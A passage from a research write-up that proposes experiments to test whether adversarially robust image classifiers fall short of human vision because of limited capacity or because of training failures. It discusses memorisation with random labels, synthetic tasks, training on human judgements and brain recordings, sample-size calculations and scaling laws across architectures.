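| Attack a model of the human viewer | Proposal | People stay accurate | People stay accurate | People's accuracy falls towards the networks' | People change their answer and keep it however long they look |
| Fit scaling laws to several architectures | Proposal | Plateaus differ between architectures under every training method | Plateaus move with the training method | All plateaus lie near people's own score under an equally strong attack | Plateaus rise to nearly 100% without the invalid pictures |

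Tests on people can show whether robust networks really fall short of human vision. Only the experiments on networks can tell a capacity limit from a training failure, because people should do well in either case.

### Training error in networks of different sizes

A network that is too small to be robust should misclassify attacked pictures even in its own training set. The usual CIFAR-10 training set is too easy for this test, because adversarially trained networks can fit its 50,000 attacked pictures and still fail on new ones. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) made the task harder by giving every picture a random label. The network then has to produce that label for every allowed perturbation of the picture, with no pattern linking pictures to labels.

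A WideResNet-28-10 trained with the TRADES loss learned nearly all the pictures at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but the same network never learned them with the standard adversarial loss. Changing the architecture, optimiser, number of attack steps or perturbation budget did not help.

Dong and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. Let J be the adversarial loss on one picture and L the ordinary loss on the same picture without any perturbation. For any two parameter settings θ₁ and θ₂, they prove that

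$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\varepsilon K$$

where K is the most that the gradient of L can change per unit of change in the picture. As θ₁ and θ₂ move together, the first term on the right shrinks to zero but 2εK does not. A tiny parameter update can therefore change the gradient abruptly, because the worst perturbation may jump from one corner of the box to another. TRADES also trains on clean pictures, which the network memorises first. When Dong and colleagues added a clean loss to the standard method and gradually phased it out, that method fitted the random labels too.

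Anyone who had tried only the standard loss would have concluded that the network was too small. The small MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, which gave the same answer for every digit, may also have failed for some reason other than their size.

A full version of the experiment would vary the network's size, the number of training images (from 50,000 to perhaps 100 million synthetic ones) and the training method together. For each network size and dataset, it would record the best accuracy that any method reached on attacked training images. If network size is the limit, this accuracy should drop as the dataset grows, and drop sooner for smaller networks.

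The experimenters could then take a small network that failed to become robust and train it to copy the outputs of a larger one that succeeded. If the copy is robust, the small network had enough capacity to be robust. If it isn't, a capacity limit becomes more likely but not certain, because copying also relies on gradient descent, which may not find a robust solution even if the small network can represent one.

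Wrong labels are the main confound. Dong and colleagues argue that some attacked pictures near a class boundary no longer match their original labels, and that memorising such labels causes robust overfitting. A network might then need extra parameters only to memorise wrong labels, so people should first check the labels on a sample of the attacked training pictures.

### Artificial images with a known rule

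With artificial images, a researcher can write down a parameter setting that solves the task and then check whether training finds it. Suppose a picture contains two patches, each either plain grey or striped, and the label depends on whether they match. The stripes lie 64 steps above and below the grey. A filter that multiplies a patch by a striped template of +1s and −1s and averages the result reads 64 for stripes and 0 for grey. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move this reading by at most 8, so a threshold at 32 always gives the right answer. Call the two answers a and b, each 0 or 1. The network then computes

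$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

which is 1 if the patches match and 0 if they don't. To tempt the network, the background could also contain a faint pattern, 4 steps high, that always reveals the label and that the attacker can reverse.

Writing the weights by hand would prove that a small network can express a perfectly accurate and robust rule. The experimenters would then run adversarial training from random weights and, separately, from the handwritten weights with some noise added. If training keeps the handwritten solution but never reaches it from a random start, the problem is that training fails to find it. If training abandons the solution, the loss or the optimiser favours a different one. Adding more patches to the comparison would show how quickly the required network size grows with the number of patches.

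A shortage of data could still confound the test. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) lists this among four mutually exclusive reasons for vulnerability. Two of the others are that no robust classifier exists and that finding one takes too much computation. The paper also gives evidence against the data explanation. If a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it, provided that the images in each class come from something close to a smooth generator. Experimenters can build artificial images that meet this condition, which leaves computation and capacity as the remaining explanations.

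Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A bayes-optimal view on adversarial examples*, come closest to this design. They constructed realistic image datasets for which they could calculate the best possible classifier, and found that convolutional networks learned a fragile classifier even when the best one was robust. On the same data, a support vector machine with a radial basis function, which scores a new input by its similarity to selected training examples, consistently became robust. They found the same trend with real images.

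The data therefore contained enough information to learn a robust classifier. But the support vector machine has a different architecture, so its success does not show that the convolutional networks could express a robust classifier. Completing the experiment would require training a convolutional network to reproduce the best classifier's scores on a huge number of perturbed images.

A nearest-neighbour classifier could be another reference because it needs no optimisation. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, this classifier resists any small perturbation of its training images and becomes highly accurate on attacked test images as the training set grows. The paper concludes that adversarially trained networks are less robust. Experimenters could first check that the classifier is also accurate on artificial images,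 where more data is very easy to generate. It may not be accurate on photographs.

The design's weakness is that photographs may need a much more complicated rule than any a researcher can write down, so success on a simple rule wouldn't show why robust networks fall short on photographs. Failure on a simple rule would still be strong evidence of a training problem.

### Training on human judgements

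If a network of ordinary size learned from people's answers and became as robust as they are, that size would have to be enough to express the features people use. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with attacked photographs, although large collections of human judgements exist. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) describes 511,400 judgements of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 for each picture. Paying the 2,571 participants $1.50 each for about 15 minutes of work cost less than $4,000 in total. But they saw only unmodified pictures, so their answers don't directly show how perturbations affect people's judgements.

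Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, used pictures on which people disagree. They generated handwritten digits that left a classifier undecided or made two classifiers give different answers, and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. Further training on these judgements made five kinds of classifier better at predicting people's choices. For VGG, a convolutional network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74. This suggests that existing architectures can capture much of how people respond to ambiguous digits, although training on ordinary labels had not taught them to. Resisting an attack is a different task, though, because an attacker searches for the network's worst error.

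This search is also the main difficulty with the proposed experiment, because people cannot label new perturbations at every training step. A network trained on one fixed set of attacked pictures may still fail against new perturbations. The experimenters would have to work in rounds, each time attacking the current network, showing the resulting pictures to people and retraining the network. With ten judgements for each of 10,000 pictures per round, five rounds would take about as many human judgements as the CIFAR-10 collection contains.

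The final test should use held-out photographs and a new attack on the finished network. A control network should receive the same pictures with their original labels, to separate the effect of people's answers from that of more adversarial training. Failure would be only weak evidence of a capacity limit, because the experiment may have used too few judgements or rounds.

### Training on brain recordings

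Brain recordings provide many measurements per picture instead of a single answer. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques. They then trained networks to classify objects while making the networks' late-stage activations more like the recordings. Networks that more closely resembled the cortex of animals not used in training were more robust, and their answers agreed better with people's.

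However, the ℓ∞ budget in Dapello and colleagues' attacks was only 1/1020, one thirty-second of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The gains extended to pictures with different image statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings, so the networks may have learned features of particular objects rather than a general way of being robust. Dapello and colleagues call for larger sets of recordings.

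In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used human brain scans to train models that predict the activity of seven visual areas. They needed predictions because the participants had seen far fewer pictures than a network needs for training. They then trained ResNet-18 networks to classify ImageNet pictures while matching the predicted activity of one area. Matching V1 or V2 made a network somewhat more robust, matching V4 helped more, and matching an area near the end of the ventral visual pathway helped most. The order was the same under several attacks, including AutoAttack.

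These networks shared an architecture, so the gain came from what they learned. Their published scores are relative to each network's clean accuracy, so they are hard to compare with a leaderboard. Adversarial training had also already shown that ordinary architectures can express more robust classifiers. A stronger experiment would adversarially train one architecture at 4/255, with and without brain recordings. If the recordings added many points of robust accuracy at the same network size, the best robust networks could not be at the limit of their capacity.

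Networks may learn different things from the two methods. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares networks with recordings from macaque V4 and inferior temporal cortex. Nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks were no more similar to the recordings than ordinary networks. They had also become much less similar to the ordinary networks, so adversarial training had changed their features without bringing them closer to the monkeys'.

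Experiments that train networks on brain data need careful controls, because an extra training task can help for reasons unrelated to the brain. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) reports that in earlier work with V1 recordings, random noise with similar statistics improved networks about as much as the recordings did. The paper's own experiments tested distortions such as compression, not adversarial attacks, and one of the three training methods worked just as well with randomised recordings as with real ones.

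Shao, Ma and colleagues partly answer this concern. They guided some networks with an untrained model and others with predicted activity for the wrong pictures, and neither kind became noticeably more robust. But brain activity for the right picture may also reflect simple properties of its pixels. *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that the similarities between pictures in one such model of brain activity closely followed their pixel similarities. Training networks to match a target computed only from the pictures also made them more robust to attackers who could query the network but not see its gradients. Future experiments should therefore include a pixel-based target as a control.

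Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether guided networks are more robust because they use the same level of detail as people (*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*). They found that the more robust guided networks relied more on the band of spatial frequencies that people need (a rank correlation of 0.98). They then trained other networks on pictures in which mainly this band remained informative. These networks also relied more on the band, but they became less robust than ordinary ones. The preference for the human band therefore seems to accompany the robustness gained from brain data without causing it.

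### Removing non-robust features from pictures

If people rely on non-robust features, they should classify pictures less accurately when those features are missing. The robustified pictures of Ilyas and colleagues seem suitable for this test, but apparently no one has published an experiment in which people viewed them.

The closest evidence comes from metamers, which researchers make in a similar way. Feather and colleagues found that people recognise more metamers of robust networks than of ordinary ones, but not all of them. The metamers people fail to recognise may lack non-robust features, or they may lack robust features that the network never learned and so did not preserve. Robustified pictures have the same problem because, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, they contain less information about the original training set.

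Other experiments have removed much cruder features. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues showed people greyscale pictures, silhouettes, outlines and patches of texture, with only five or ten people seeing each kind. An attacker could not remove an object's colours or interior within the usual limit on perturbation size, so people's accuracy on these pictures is not evidence about non-robust features.

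A change in people's answers would count against their robustness only if the altered picture stayed within the perturbation budget. Researchers could search within that budget for a version of the picture that makes several ordinary networks assign roughly equal probability to every class but hardly changes a robust network's activations. Viewers would see either this version or one with the same perturbation turned upside down, a control used by Elsayed and colleagues. If people rely on the features that the upright perturbation erases, they should be less accurate with it than with the control.

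The number of judgements depends on the expected effect. Suppose people classify 95% of the control pictures correctly and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, gives the number of independent judgements for each condition:

$$n=\frac{\Big[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{(0.730+0.312)^2}{0.05^2}\approx 435$$

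Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes a sample of about 8,200. Small perturbations generated from ordinary networks have had tiny effects on people, so a smaller study could easily miss a real effect.

Judgements are rarely independent, because some viewers are more careful than others and some pictures are harder. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, each person judged 168 pictures and each picture had ten viewers. If a new experiment did the same, and the correlation was 0.02 between one viewer's answers to different pictures and 0.3 between different viewers' answers to one picture, the required number of judgements would grow by a factor of 1 + 167 × 0.02 + 9 × 0.3, or about 7. Each condition would then need roughly 3,060 judgements, from 18 viewers and 306 pictures. The correlations are guesses that a pilot study would have to replace, but the total is feasible, since Reznik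 and colleagues collected 10,080 judgements. Their analysis also allowed for both kinds of dependence by resampling viewers and pictures.

### Attacking a model of the viewer

Researchers could tailor an attack to a person by fitting a network to that person's answers and computing gradients through it. They would then attack the fitted network at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet, and show the perturbed images to the same person. If people are only as robust as the best networks, their accuracy should fall towards that of the best networks as the fitted network matches their answers more closely.

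Wei and colleagues have done something similar without a pixel budget. They trained a separate network for each of their 246 participants, and 241 of these networks predicted their participant's choices better than the shared network did. They then used the networks of two participants to generate digits that those two people should read differently. The two people disagreed as intended more often on these digits than on random ones. This shows that models can find differences between two people's category boundaries. But because the digits were new pictures rather than small changes to existing ones, it doesn't show that those boundaries lie close to ordinary pictures.

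Researchers have also attacked models of single recording sites in monkeys (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, 2022), but the proposed experiment has to measure a person's answers directly.

A large fall in accuracy would be informative, but no fall might only mean that the fitted network is a poor copy of the person. To estimate how much of the effect the method misses, the experimenters could test a robust network in place of the person. They would fit a second network to the robust network's answers, using as many judgements as they have from people, and attack the robust network through this copy. If a direct attack lowered the robust network's accuracy by 20 points and the attack through the copy lowered it by 6, the method would recover less than a third of the full effect, and a fall of 3 points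 in people might correspond to 10 under a direct attack. This estimate would be rough because it assumes that a person is about as easy to copy as a network.

The experimenters also need viewers who have not seen the original pictures to judge the successful attacks without a time limit. If most of them agree with the fooled person, the picture may have changed class. The experimenters can then use the new judgements to improve the model for another round, which makes the test more like the repeated, tailored attacks that networks face.

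### Scaling laws for several architectures

The one detailed scaling study of robust CIFAR-10 networks used only WideResNets, so its plateau near 90% might be caused by the task or by that architecture. Fitting the same kind of formula to convolutional networks, transformers and generative classifiers could show which. Error that persists in every family probably comes from the images, the attack or the training method. If one family has a clearly lower plateau than the others under every training method, its architecture is the likely cause.

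Architecture may matter a little. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues, who modified the WideResNet design and raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.07%. But we can't tell from a difference at one model size whether the plateau moved, since the new design might only reach the same plateau sooner.

The main WideResNet fit used forty training runs, and each new architecture family would need about as many. The training recipe should also be tuned for each family. Ideally, each family would be trained with at least two quite different methods, because a plateau that changes with the method is not a limit of the architecture.

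A comparison of network families should report clean and robust accuracy separately. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula to the TRADES loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images, so two families could have the same loss but a different balance between the two. Their quicker PGD attack also gave scores about one point higher than AutoAttack did, and this difference may vary between architectures. The comparison should therefore also test the largest networks in each family with stronger attacks adapted to their design.

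It is hard to test every family on "the same valid images" because each network gets its own perturbations. A photograph of a horse may still look like a horse after an attack on a transformer, but look like a dog after an attack on a WideResNet. Human viewers therefore have to judge a random sample of each network's failures. If a network fails on about a quarter of the test pictures, 500 failures would be enough to estimate the invalid share of the whole test set to within about one percentage point. With ten viewers per picture, that is 5,000 judgements per network.

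Even then, each plateau would be an extrapolated estimate. Two formulas fitted to the WideResNet results give plateaus of about 90% and 87%, so without much larger training runs, a three-point difference between families would be weak evidence that their plateaus differ. The comparison also cannot rule out a limit shared by all the chosen families.

### Fair comparisons with people

Participants in these experiments have years of visual experience. At three glances per second and 16 waking hours a day, a 20-year-old has had about 1.3 billion glances, roughly four times the 300 million distinct synthetic images that the best CIFAR-10 network trained on. The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. People see objects move, turn and pass behind one another, while the network sees unrelated still pictures. A network may therefore fall short because it lacks experience rather than capacity.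 Using artificial categories that are new to both people and networks would reduce this advantage, but people would still bring their general knowledge of shapes and surfaces.

People correct some hasty mistakes when they can look for longer, so each human experiment should include both brief and unlimited viewing. Reznik and colleagues let people take as long as they wanted, so their results cannot show what people would answer at a glance.

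A 32-by-32 picture is tiny on a modern screen, so experimenters have to enlarge it for people. If they do this by smoothing between pixels, they may accidentally weaken fine perturbations that the network receives in full. The network should get the same enlarged picture, and the attacker should know how the enlargement works. The experimenters should also keep the viewing distance constant, because fine detail disappears as a viewer moves away.

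The choice of norm can favour either people or networks, because each norm allows perturbations that another forbids. People might do well under one norm and badly under another, and robust networks usually do best under the norm they trained on. For each norm, experimenters could increase the budget until people and networks reach the same error rate, as Gaziv and colleagues did for ℓ2 perturbations, rather than compare accuracy at one fixed budget. If people tolerated perturbations twice as large as networks could under ℓ2 but five times as large under ℓ∞, an explanation would have to account for both ratios.
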